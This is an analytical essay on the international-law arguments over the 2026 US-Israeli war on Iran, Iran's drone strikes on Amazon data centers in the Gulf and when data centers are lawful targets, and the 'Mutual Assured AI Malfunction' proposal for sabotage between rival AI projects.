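On February 28, 2026, the two countries carried out nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and much of the senior military command, according to Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026). Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) reports that American missiles also hit a school and killed around 170 people, most of them children. American and Iranian negotiators had just held a third round of indirect talks and were preparing for more in Vienna, according to a UN meeting summary in Iran Watch's *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* (2026).

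The American aims were now much broader. The US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) begins with American forces, shipping and regional allies. It mentions the nuclear program only in the second paragraph, where it says Iran was expanding its missile force to shield the program. Trump's March 2 report to Congress (White House, 2026) lists missile sites, air defenses, command centers and the means to lay naval mines among the targets, and one of its stated purposes is to keep ships moving through the Strait of Hormuz. But more than 100 ships a day had been using the strait before the war, and Iran closed it only after the attack, according to East Idaho News' *US and Iranian negotiators reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire* (2026).

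According to a UN transcript, Danon gave the Council a numbered list of Israel's aims, which covered Iran's missile production, its naval forces and its network of armed groups. L'Orient Today's *World reactions to U.S. and Israeli strikes on Iran* (2026) reported that the U.S. and Israeli governments also called on Iranians to take power.

The wider aims weaken the nuclear argument as a justification for the whole war. Stopping uranium enrichment does not obviously require destroying a navy or killing a head of state, so those attacks are hard to defend as proportionate to the nuclear threat. But the wider aims do not prove that the nuclear reason was a pretext, since Israel had named missiles as a threat from the start.

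### A last window of opportunity

In a June 2025 letter, Israel called that month "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, gives the fullest version of this argument in a footnote to the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He considers a government that openly wants to destroy another state. Once that government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, he reasons, a defensive strike may come too late to save anyone, so the last effective chance to protect the other state's population comes before the government has the weapon.

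One defense of the June 2025 operation, published in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, is that Israel acted within that window. On this account, Iran was very close to being able to assemble weapons, and every reasonable peaceful alternative had failed. Michael Schmitt, a prominent scholar of the law of war, was also open to treating the 2025 operation as lawful anticipatory self-defense. But shortly before the 2026 attack, he and two colleagues found no similar justification for a new attack.

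Israel's argument depends on showing that Iran would use a bomb as well as build one. It cites decades of Iranian threats, including Khamenei's statement in May 2025 that Israel was a "cancerous tumor" that would be eradicated. Critics reply that threats and growing capability do not amount to an imminent attack. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, quoted by Middle East Eye, found the 2025 operation "almost certainly illegal."

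The American government took the critics' side in 1981, when it said that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify defensive force. Brian Finucane, who once helped draft American letters to the UN Security Council on the use of force, quotes the statement in Just Security. Ambassador Kirkpatrick had taken a less strict position in her speech to the Council after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, criticizing Israel mainly for not exhausting diplomacy.

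People outside the attacking government also can't easily tell when a window is closing. Shortly before the 2026 war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was "not enriching right now." The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Yet eight months after the supposed last window, Danon again told the Council that the attackers were preventing an "irreversible and immediate threat." Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed that Iran was renewing its programs at new sites that bombs could not reach. If he was right, a second window could have been closing, but only secret intelligence could show it.

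Senaratne and Mahingoda's *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold* calls this relabeling of speculative threats as imminent ones "imminence inflation" and also finds it in the case for invading Iraq. In 2026, American officials were inconsistent about which attack was imminent. Trump said that Iran was going to attack first. Rubio suggested that Israel was about to strike anyway and that Iran would then have hit American forces, though he later backed away from this.

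### The claim that the war had never ended

In April 2026 Rubinstein dropped imminence as a justification and argued instead, in a US State Department statement, that the United States and Israel were already at war with Iran. Iran and the militias it supported had attacked American forces more than 100 times between 2021 and 2024, and Iran had fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024. He argued that the June 2025 ceasefire was only a pause because no party had agreed to end the conflict and all of them had planned for more fighting. In his view, a state in an ongoing war does not have to show again that an attack is imminent. He added that it does not have to reassess necessity and proportionality either, though he thought the United States had met both requirements.

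Finucane's reply in Just Security, *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, first disputes the department's account of the facts. Trump had declared an "Official END" to the June 2025 war, and the State Department had listed it among eight wars he had ended. Iran's 2024 barrages followed Israeli attacks, including one that killed Iranian officials at a government building in Damascus. The department's statement identifies no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel between the end of the June 2025 war and February 2026.

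He then accuses Rubinstein of confusing jus in bello with jus ad bellum. Jus in bello gives legal protection to people in the fighting, and it applies whenever an armed conflict exists, even one brought about by the capture of a single soldier. It does not determine who had the right to start the conflict. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's full invasion in 2022 lawful. Rubinstein's main authority is a 2016 speech by an earlier legal adviser, who said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess imminence before each action. The speech did not extend this to necessity. Finucane argues that the American case fails most clearly on necessity, because Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week.

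Israel has a better version of the argument than the United States does. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors, set it out in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). They considered Israel's June 2025 operation part of its defense against an ongoing attack, because Iran was substantially involved in the assaults by Hamas and other groups since October 2023. The International Court of Justice requires roughly this degree of involvement, and does not treat arming or supplying a group as an armed attack in itself. But Shany and Cohen think the argument was much weaker by 2026, because Israel had reached ceasefires with Iran and Hamas and the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program.

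Rosa Freedman, a law professor at the University of Reading, defends the 2026 strikes on broader grounds. She told DW that lawyers should read the rules in light of the UN's purpose and the danger Iran had posed to its region for decades. Her approach avoids the technical problems with the other arguments, but it lets each government decide when the purpose of the Charter outweighs its text.

The ongoing-war argument could permit more force than the last-window argument. If old attacks and an uneasy truce are enough to count as an ongoing war, India and Pakistan could each claim a standing right to bomb the other. But the ongoing-war argument requires an earlier attack, so a state could not use it against a rival that had only made technological progress.

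### Rodin on what triggers self-defense

In the podcast episode *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, David Rodin, a philosopher who specializes in the ethics of war, discusses the Iran war with Gildea in terms of individual rights. Rodin argues that people start with equal rights not to be attacked, and that someone loses that protection only by taking a wrongful step that begins an attack. The harm can still be far off, so you may use force today against a man who has started a machine that will kill you in a year, if nothing else will stop it.

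Certainty about the future is not enough without such a step. Rodin imagines a man who is having an affair with the wife of a violently jealous husband and watches the husband leaf through papers that contain a letter about it. Even if the man knows that the husband will read the letter and try to kill him, he is not permitted to kill the husband first, because so far the husband has only looked through some papers.

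A supporter of the war could answer that Iran had taken a wrongful step by declaring hostile intentions and enriching uranium. Rodin replies with what he calls the conspiracy paradox. If a state becomes a legitimate target by announcing a future attack and preparing for it, then so does a state that declares a policy of preventive war and prepares to carry it out. The reasoning that would permit the United States to attack Iran would therefore also permit Iran to attack the United States.

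One objection to the paradox is that Iran threatened to destroy another country, while the United States threatened only to stop Iran. Rodin thinks each side in a long rivalry can plausibly say this about the other. He is probably right that rivals suspect each other, but his answer is weaker when one government openly calls for a neighbor's destruction. The paradox is most convincing against a general doctrine of prevention, such as the American strategy of 2002.

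Rodin would allow necessary and proportionate force to stop attacks that Iran sponsored. He would also consider force justified if there was evidence that Iran had or nearly had nuclear weapons and was very likely to use them, but he sees no such evidence. He also doubts that war was necessary, because the 2015 nuclear agreement had limited enrichment and provided for inspections until Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

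### How other states reacted

Russia called the American strikes of June 2025 a "gross violation" of international law, and Iraq also condemned them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Just Security noted that month that France and Germany had reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Britain told the Security Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" the threat from Iran's nuclear program, and that British forces had not taken part.

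Reactions in 2026 were more varied. The table draws mainly on Shany and Cohen's survey and the UN's summary of the emergency meeting on February 28.

| Response to the 2026 attack | Governments and organizations |
|---|---|
| Supported it | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania |
| Shared its aims without judging its legality | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand |
| Said it broke the rules but was justified | Belgium |
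| Criticized its legality | Spain, Italy, France, Norway |
| Condemned it | Russia, China, Pakistan |
| Condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation | African Union |
| Condemned Iran's retaliation and avoided judging the attack | Gulf Cooperation Council, European Union |

Some governments fit more than one row. France also blamed Iran for the escalation. Britain avoided the legal question in public but at first restricted military cooperation with the United States, which Finucane takes as a sign that Britain thought the war illegal. The European Union's joint statements did not mention the United States or Israel. Opinio Juris' *Active, Articulated Silence* (2026) argues that this omission may itself break international law, because states and international organizations must not recognize the results of a serious breach as lawful.

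On March 11 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbors. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained. A record 135 states sponsored it, according to the Center for Israel Education (2026). The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, and China's ambassador objected that it ignored the root cause of the conflict.

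Russia then proposed a text that urged all parties to stop fighting without naming any of them. It failed with four votes in favor, two against and nine abstentions, as Mishra (2026) reports in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*. Latvia's ambassador said she agreed with the values in the text but could not support it because Russia was violating them every day. Neither the Council nor the General Assembly appears to have voted on whether the strikes on Iran were legal.

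### Acceptance or alignment?

The Council's votes in 2026 are poor evidence that governments now accept preventive force, even though its response was mild compared with its unanimous condemnation of Israel after the 1981 Osirak raid. The United States had not taken part in that raid and was willing to criticize it, but in 2026 it was one of the attackers and could have vetoed any condemnation. Latvia's explanation also shows that a country could vote against a ceasefire text because of who proposed it.

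Shany and Cohen think the mild reactions reflect more than fear of Trump. Iran had killed many thousands of protesters in January 2026, and it attacked its neighbors once the war began. They suggest that many governments stopped regarding Iran as a legitimate member of international society and judged the war illegal but legitimate, as others had judged NATO's intervention in Kosovo. They also suggest that some states may be reviving the older idea of a right to self-preservation when international institutions leave a country exposed to destruction. They would find a consensus on such a right highly problematic.

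Several statements by Western leaders support their first explanation. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect and that this was not the time to lecture allies. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the norms but called it justified for global security. Neither claimed that the law had changed. Belgium's position depends on the old rule, since an operation can be a justified exception only if a rule still forbids it.

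*Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026), a reply to Shany and Cohen, raises the more basic objection that a new customary rule has to be open to every state, and that neither attacker proposed one it would let its enemies use. Iran had few friends, so support should have been easy to win, but the attackers did not ask the Security Council or the General Assembly for it, and probably could not have won nine votes in the Council even without a veto. The reply also rejects the comparison with Kosovo because neither attacker presented the war as a mission to prevent atrocities or limited its force to that purpose.

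The best evidence that the rule against preventive force survives is the attackers' legal arguments. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule. The United States did this in 2026 when it claimed self-defense in an existing war and did not claim a right of prevention. The greater danger is that governments keep the rule in name but stretch "imminent" and "ongoing" until it forbids very little. Rubinstein's footnote stretches these terms considerably, and few American allies publicly objected to it.

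### What happened to the nuclear program

The strikes did serious damage. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in late October 2026 that the agency had seen no work since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The halt has lasted longer than many critics of the strikes expected. But Grossi's statement covers only the sites the agency can watch from a distance, and Iran may be waiting for the war to end before rebuilding.

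The IAEA has lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The agency estimates that this would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The uranium is probably still under the bombed sites, but nobody outside Iran can confirm it. Inspectors were due to visit a plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and they still do not know exactly where it is. Diplomats suspect that it is in a tunnel complex, and satellites have photographed vehicles moving nearby.

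Iran has kept inspectors away from its nuclear facilities, except for the Bushehr power plant, which they visited in September 2026. The IAEA reported on November 13 that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

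Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on November 15 that inspectors would not see the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions. He suspected the agency wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked. His suspicion is self-serving, but an inspector's report on the damage would help anyone planning another attack.

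At the start of December, the war did not look close to ending. The two sides had agreed to a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, then met again in September, but they were still in a standoff over the Strait of Hormuz, according to Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026).

The attacks therefore delayed Iran's nuclear program but also reduced what outsiders know about it. Iraq moved its work out of inspectors' sight after Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor, and Iran has shut inspectors out of its declared sites. Without inspections, the attackers have to rely more on secret intelligence when they decide whether to strike again, and other states are less able to check the attackers' claims.

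### Does the precedent extend to AI programs?

The attacks probably lower the political bar for striking a program that is not yet a weapon. A government that wanted to bomb a rival's data centers could point out that two states attacked an unfinished nuclear program and kept most of their allies. The legal bar has moved less, because the United States relied on years of alleged Iranian attacks, and most AI rivals have no such history. An attacker might cite a record of hacking instead, but it would have to show that the hacking was serious enough to count as an armed attack.

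The last-window argument would be easier to adapt to AGI, but the attacker would lack much of the evidence that Israel had. Iran had threatened Israel for decades, an international agency had found it in breach of its obligations, and inspectors had measured uranium enriched far beyond what a power plant needs. There is no agreed way to measure how close an AI model is to becoming a weapon. An attacker without proof of hostile intent would have only the balance-of-power argument, which Rodin and Walzer both reject.

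The precedent does not extend to nuclear-armed states. By Rubinstein's reasoning, the last effective opportunity to attack comes before the enemy has a nuclear weapon and the means to deliver it. China and the United States have had both for decades, so by that reasoning it is too late to disarm either safely. Even without a nuclear weapon, Iran closed a strait that had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas, and it fired on its neighbors, including by striking Gulf data centers in March 2026. A nuclear-armed state could do far more damage if it thought an attack on its AI program threatened its survival.

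This precedent most endangers states that build or host advanced AI but have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Finucane warns that the war may persuade more governments to seek a bomb as a deterrent, since being close to having one did not protect Iran. A state that expected others to fear its data centers would have another reason to seek one.

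## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers in March 2026

Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates at the start of March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented deliberate targeting of such commercial data centers in a military operation. Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, and it said the sites were helping its enemies fight. It did not claim to be slowing anyone's AI development. The case therefore helps to show when a data center is a lawful target, but it is of little help in judging whether a state may start a war to stop a rival's AI program.

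### The strikes and the damage

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones, far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. According to AWS's public log, objects struck a data center in one UAE zone at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1 and started a fire, and firefighters cut the power. A second UAE zone and one in Bahrain failed about 17 hours later, on the morning of March 2. This gap probably explains why UNIDIR dates the strikes to March 1, while *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives March 2.

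The two UAE sites took direct hits. In Bahrain a drone landed near the data center, and Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether Iran narrowly missed it or was aiming at something else. The Iranian news agency Fars said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

Banks, payment companies and the taxi and delivery app Careem lost service. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) adds that government bodies also relied on the damaged systems. An early report, the Associated Press's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), called the disruption localized and limited. The disruption stayed within the region but lasted much longer than AWS expected.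 On March 2, AWS thought recovery would take at least a day. By the end of April, it expected recovery to take several months, and the whole Bahrain region was offline because a second zone there had failed.

On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone hit. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

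### Iran's reasons

Fars said Iran had attacked "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran also claimed that the US military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

Iran's stated reasons shifted somewhat during the war. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) reported that on March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 American companies and accused US technology and AI firms of helping to design and track assassinations. Two days later the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's center in Bahrain in retaliation for such killings, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). In July they claimed another strike there, this time with cruise missiles. Neither Amazon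 nor the American and Bahraini governments had confirmed it when Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared. By then, AWS's Bahrain region had been offline for months.

Iran came closest to threatening frontier AI on April 3, when a Revolutionary Guards general published a video with satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. He said Iran would strike the campus if President Trump carried out a threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). Even then, Iran was threatening an expensive AI site to deter attacks on its own infrastructure.

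RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, to make ordinary people feel the war's effects, and to disrupt or learn about military computing. The first two motives would explain the strikes even if Iran knew nothing about who used the servers, which RUSI thinks is very likely.

The United States and Israel reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. SMEX, a digital-rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa, cites reports that one had links to the Revolutionary Guards.

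### The two-part test

Jus in bello, the law governing how wars are fought, binds both sides equally, so whether Iran was defending itself does not affect whether it could lawfully bomb a particular building. This law also covered Iran's attacks on the UAE and Bahrain, because Iran's bombing started an armed conflict with them.

A building is civilian, and protected from attack, unless it meets the definition of a military objective in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

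The definition first requires that the building's "nature, location, purpose or use" make an effective contribution to military action. For a commercial data center, the relevant criteria are its current use and its purpose, which means its intended future use. An article in Just Security describes this as a fairly low bar. A data center would meet it by storing intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI, but not by keeping personnel files on park rangers. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not by itself satisfy the requirement, because the military work has to be done in the particular building.

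Destroying the building must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Under the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war, the advantage need not be immediate, but it cannot be merely hypothetical or speculative.

The attacker has to establish all this before it strikes. Under the prevailing view, it must treat the building as civilian if doubt remains. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) points out that a state may not strike first and find out later what the building was for. Iran came close to admitting that it had done this when it said it attacked the sites to identify their function. The claim about intelligence analysis and war simulations would be a better defense, but no public evidence supports it.

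The claim has some basis, since the US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. Just Security doubts that the military stored sensitive data in the Gulf, because American rules generally keep such data in the United States or on military premises. It says the military is more likely to have run AI there, since computing close to the fighting reduces delays. Nobody has shown publicly that any military used these three sites.

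### Dual use

Many data centers serve both armed forces and civilians. Under the dominant view, one qualifying military use makes the entire building a military objective. An attack on it can still be illegal if it violates the rules on proportionality or precautions.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to do whatever is feasible to reduce that harm. For example, the attacker might be able to disable the military servers with a cyber operation, or hit only the part of the building that houses them.

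Governments disagree about how to count civilian losses inside a data center. The United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be attacked in parts as a single target. If an army used 50 of a data center's 1,000 servers, they would give no weight to the loss of the 950 civilian servers, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would weigh that loss. Under either view, the attacker must consider the people inside and any damage to the neighborhood.

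Much of what people in the Gulf lost might not count as harm in the legal assessment. Inconvenience does not count, and losing access to a bank account counts only if it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers disagree about whether a computer system's loss of function is enough by itself, and about whether data is an object that the law protects. If data is not protected, the records that AWS's customers permanently lost add nothing to the harm beyond the value of the wrecked servers. That is hard to defend, because a company that loses the only copy of its accounts cannot replace it the way Amazon can replace a server.

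The state that uses or hosts a data center also has a duty to take feasible steps to protect civilians, such as keeping military work in separate buildings. South Korea built a dedicated military data center, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 left civilian services unaffected. Hickey and colleagues warn that separating military and civilian work with software may not protect the hardware they share, and add that many companies cannot yet separate the two physically.

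### How backups change the calculation

Cloud companies can store copies of data in several places and move work between them. If an army's files survive elsewhere, destroying one data center gains the attacker less. Just Security concludes that the advantage can still be definite, so the site remains a military objective, but that a smaller advantage justifies less civilian harm. UNIDIR, by contrast, writes that any assessment of the advantage must disregard backups.

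UNIDIR and Just Security disagree less than they appear to, since both reject the idea that backups make a military data center immune from attack. UNIDIR is discussing the definition of a military objective and does not say whether backups matter later, when the attacker weighs civilian harm. On that question Just Security has the better argument, because proportionality depends on how much the attacker actually expects to gain.

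Backups can reduce both the military gain from a strike and the harm to civilians. AWS's main storage service kept working normally after the first UAE zone lost power, but requests began failing at a high rate once the second zone went down. The second strike would have done more harm than the first to an army or a bank that relied on the service.

In Bahrain, the company urged customers to leave after the first strike, and most did so before the region went offline in April. Any military customer had the same warning, so the later attack may have hurt mainly customers who were slow or unable to move.

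AWS suggested that its Gulf customers move their workloads to the United States, Europe or the Asia Pacific region. If an army's cloud service were moved abroad in this way, an attacker might have to strike it there to cut it off completely. UNIDIR warns that a state at war could feel compelled to strike data centers in neutral countries, far from the fighting.

### Four views of the strikes

The strictest view comes from Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article for the international-law blog Opinio Juris.

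| Source | Can a mixed-use data center be a lawful target? | View of Iran's strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security | Yes, if it meets the definition and the attack follows the other rules | No firm verdict is possible, but they were illegal if the sites had no military use, present or almost certain |
| UNIDIR | Possibly, depending mainly on the military advantage | No verdict; no public information shows that the sites were supporting military operations |
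| SMEX | It should not be, but it could become one unless operators separate military work | Destroying data centers probably does far more civilian damage than military good at present |
| Moffet and Travers | Generally not, because bombs cannot pick out the military servers | Likely war crimes |

The two analyses differ partly because they handle missing facts differently. Moffet and Travers see no sign that the sites had a military use and conclude that Iran probably attacked civilians. The Just Security analysis starts from the same lack of evidence but reaches no conclusion. An attacker must presume that a building is civilian, but a war crimes case would also depend on what Iran's commanders knew, which is not public. The strikes look unlawful on the public record, mainly because of Iran's own explanation.

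Moffet and Travers also argue that bombing a site with both military and civilian uses risks being indiscriminate. They draw on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. The manual condemns a cyberattack that disables a mostly civilian data center when a more focused one could have reached the military servers. A drone cannot be that selective, so one could infer either that drones are never acceptable against a mixed site or that an attacker must use the most precise means it has. The dominant view, that the whole building becomes a military objective, favors the second reading.

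SMEX's position concerns what the law should protect as much as what it protects now. Its director compares data centers to the electric grid and sewage systems. But the group concedes that the balance between civilian damage and military advantage may change, so it wants governments and companies to separate civilian work from military work.

### A site that trains a frontier model

A data center that trains a frontier model but runs no military system would probably not be a lawful target. An attacker would have to rely on its future military use, which can count only if it is almost certain, according to Just Security. Moffet and Travers give the example of a company that has an explicit contract to host military AI at the site. The chance that some army will eventually find a general-purpose model helpful is too vague to count.

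Having trained a model that a military uses does not by itself make a data center a legitimate target. Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana, and the US military reportedly used Claude to speed up its airstrikes on Iran. The Intercept asked whether this made the Indiana site the equivalent of a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said the answer depends on what the site is doing at the time of the attack. If it is helping to train a model that forces are using in their operations, for instance by improving how the model classifies objects, it could be a target.

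A training site is therefore most exposed while it is used under a firm military plan or to update a model that an army already uses. Many sites may eventually meet one of these conditions, because leading developers now sell to armed forces. An enemy could argue that the next version of a model sold to an army will almost certainly go to the same army.

The argument would depend on how closely a site must be linked to the fighting. A study group of the International Law Association requires a "proximate nexus," while the US Defense Department's manual says that a site's contribution to the fighting need not be direct or proximate. If other countries adopted the American standard, they could more easily justify bombing American AI training sites.

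Ukraine's strikes on Yandex in October 2026 have to meet the same test. The supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI model are military objectives only if they serve Russia's forces or are going to. President Zelensky said Ukraine was answering Russian strikes in kind, but that does not by itself show that the supercomputers meet either condition.

A preventive attack fits these rules badly. A state that bombed a training site in peacetime would start an armed conflict, so it would need a lawful reason to use force as well as a lawful target. It would usually be acting on what the finished system might do months or years later, and the ICRC's commentary on the 1977 treaty rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages." An attack motivated by fear of losing control of ASI fits even worse. Preventing an accident that endangers everyone is hard to call a military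 advantage, because the accident would not help the developer's army.

If a training site did qualify, backups would probably protect it less than they do ordinary storage. Copies of the model weights might survive, but the developer would struggle to find hundreds of thousands of spare chips in one place. Just Security accepts that destroying a center full of advanced chips for military AI could bring a considerable advantage.

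The site's engineers would normally remain civilians, whom an attacker may target only while they directly participate in hostilities. On the ICRC's interpretation, their work counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm one side in the war, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help the other side. An engineer refining a model that picks out military targets might arguably meet these conditions, but one training a general-purpose model almost certainly would not. An attacker would have to count the risk to the latter as civilian harm.

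### If the site also serves hospitals and payments

Losing a hospital's computer systems can kill people. SMEX describes staff who cannot open patient records and then make medication errors or miss operations. An attacker has to weigh such injuries and deaths under either view of dual use if it could foresee them. A payment outage is legally less serious unless it lasts long enough, or spreads widely enough, to leave people without food or medicine.

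Disruption to water and power could matter more than either. Moffet and Travers note that data centers can run the software behind desalination plants, electricity and transport. Disabling them might break a separate rule against attacking things civilians need to survive. Aid agencies also use cloud services to organize relief, so an attack could weaken the response to the harm it caused.

An attacker may not know which civilian services depend on a data center. Cloud companies do not publish which customers each site serves, and work can move between sites. This secrecy could excuse an attacker that had no way of knowing that a hospital relied on the building. But it also makes military use hard to prove, and doubt about military use protects the building. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize the civilian harm an attack would cause, because attackers must then take it into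 account.

A government might be tempted to protect its AI program by keeping hospital and payment systems in the same data centers, because an attack would then be harder to justify. Moffet and Travers ask whether armies that share commercial clouds with hospitals and schools risk using civilians as a digital shield. Moving the hospital systems elsewhere would make patients safer, but an enemy could then destroy the AI training site with less harm to civilians.

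## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposes that rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects in peacetime, to discourage any of them from racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). It appeared a year before Iran attacked data centers during a war. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

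### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one country came close to building ASI alone, other states would disable the project without waiting to learn whether that country would keep control of the system. If it did, it could invent weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including some that neutralized other countries' nuclear forces. If it lost control, the system itself might threaten everyone, so other states' survival would be at risk either way.

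They worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, distinguishes this from research in which AI only assists people. It argues that a recursion could turn a small lead into one that rivals never overcome.

A threatened state would escalate in steps, each giving the rival a chance to back down. It would begin by spying on the project and could then secretly degrade its training runs. If that failed, it could mount open cyberattacks. Kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction with missiles, bombs or drones, would come later, followed by wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that kinetic attack would probably be unnecessary because frontier projects are fairly easy to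 spy on and sabotage by other means.

The paper recommends ways to keep this standoff stable. Governments would discuss which projects they considered intolerable, and would eventually inspect each other's data centers. Developers would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. They would also avoid hardening their sites so much that sabotage became impossible.

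### A prediction and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that they could not tell whether the paper was predicting that states would sabotage each other's projects or recommending that they should. A defender of the proposal, replying beneath their article, agreed that the paper could have been clearer. The defender read it as predicting that states can cripple rival projects and have reason to do so, and as recommending that states work to keep those projects vulnerable as technology changes.

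Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later divided the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, and gave each a probability:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (70 percent).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
- If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

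Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but they illustrate how a prediction can be unlikely even when each step seems more likely than not. The chance of missile strikes would be much lower than the second figure, because that step also covers cyberattacks and hired saboteurs, which Delaney considers far more likely than missiles.

Delaney thinks that whether governments should want such a standoff depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and whether a future shared with China is better than one the United States dominates. Even if all three considerations favor MAIM, they don't show that a state has the right to attack.

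### Is a bid for superintelligence an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja claimed such a right in September 2025, in reply to a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive," which Hendrycks and Khoja say "mistakes self-defense for aggression." In their view, the state seeking total dominance through ASI is the coercive one. They argue that its bid "can be considered an act of war" and that threatening to sabotage the project can be a proportionate way to preserve the balance of power.

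This claim fails legally. The UN Charter does not use the phrase "act of war," and Article 51 allows self-defense if an armed attack occurs. Training a model is not an armed attack, whatever the government's intentions. The claim is more plausible morally, since a state that deliberately tries to put every other country at its mercy arguably wrongs them before it uses any weapon. McMahan's account of liability allows for this, because it holds that people can become liable to attack by planning a grave wrong.

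But few developers say they want to dominate the world. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how much it could speed up progress. A company might want that speed to cure diseases or to beat its competitors. If planning a recursion alone counted as an act of war, American companies would already be committing one against the rest of the world. If an act of war also requires an intention to dominate, other governments would have to prove that intention, which is as hard with AI as it was with Iraq's reactor.

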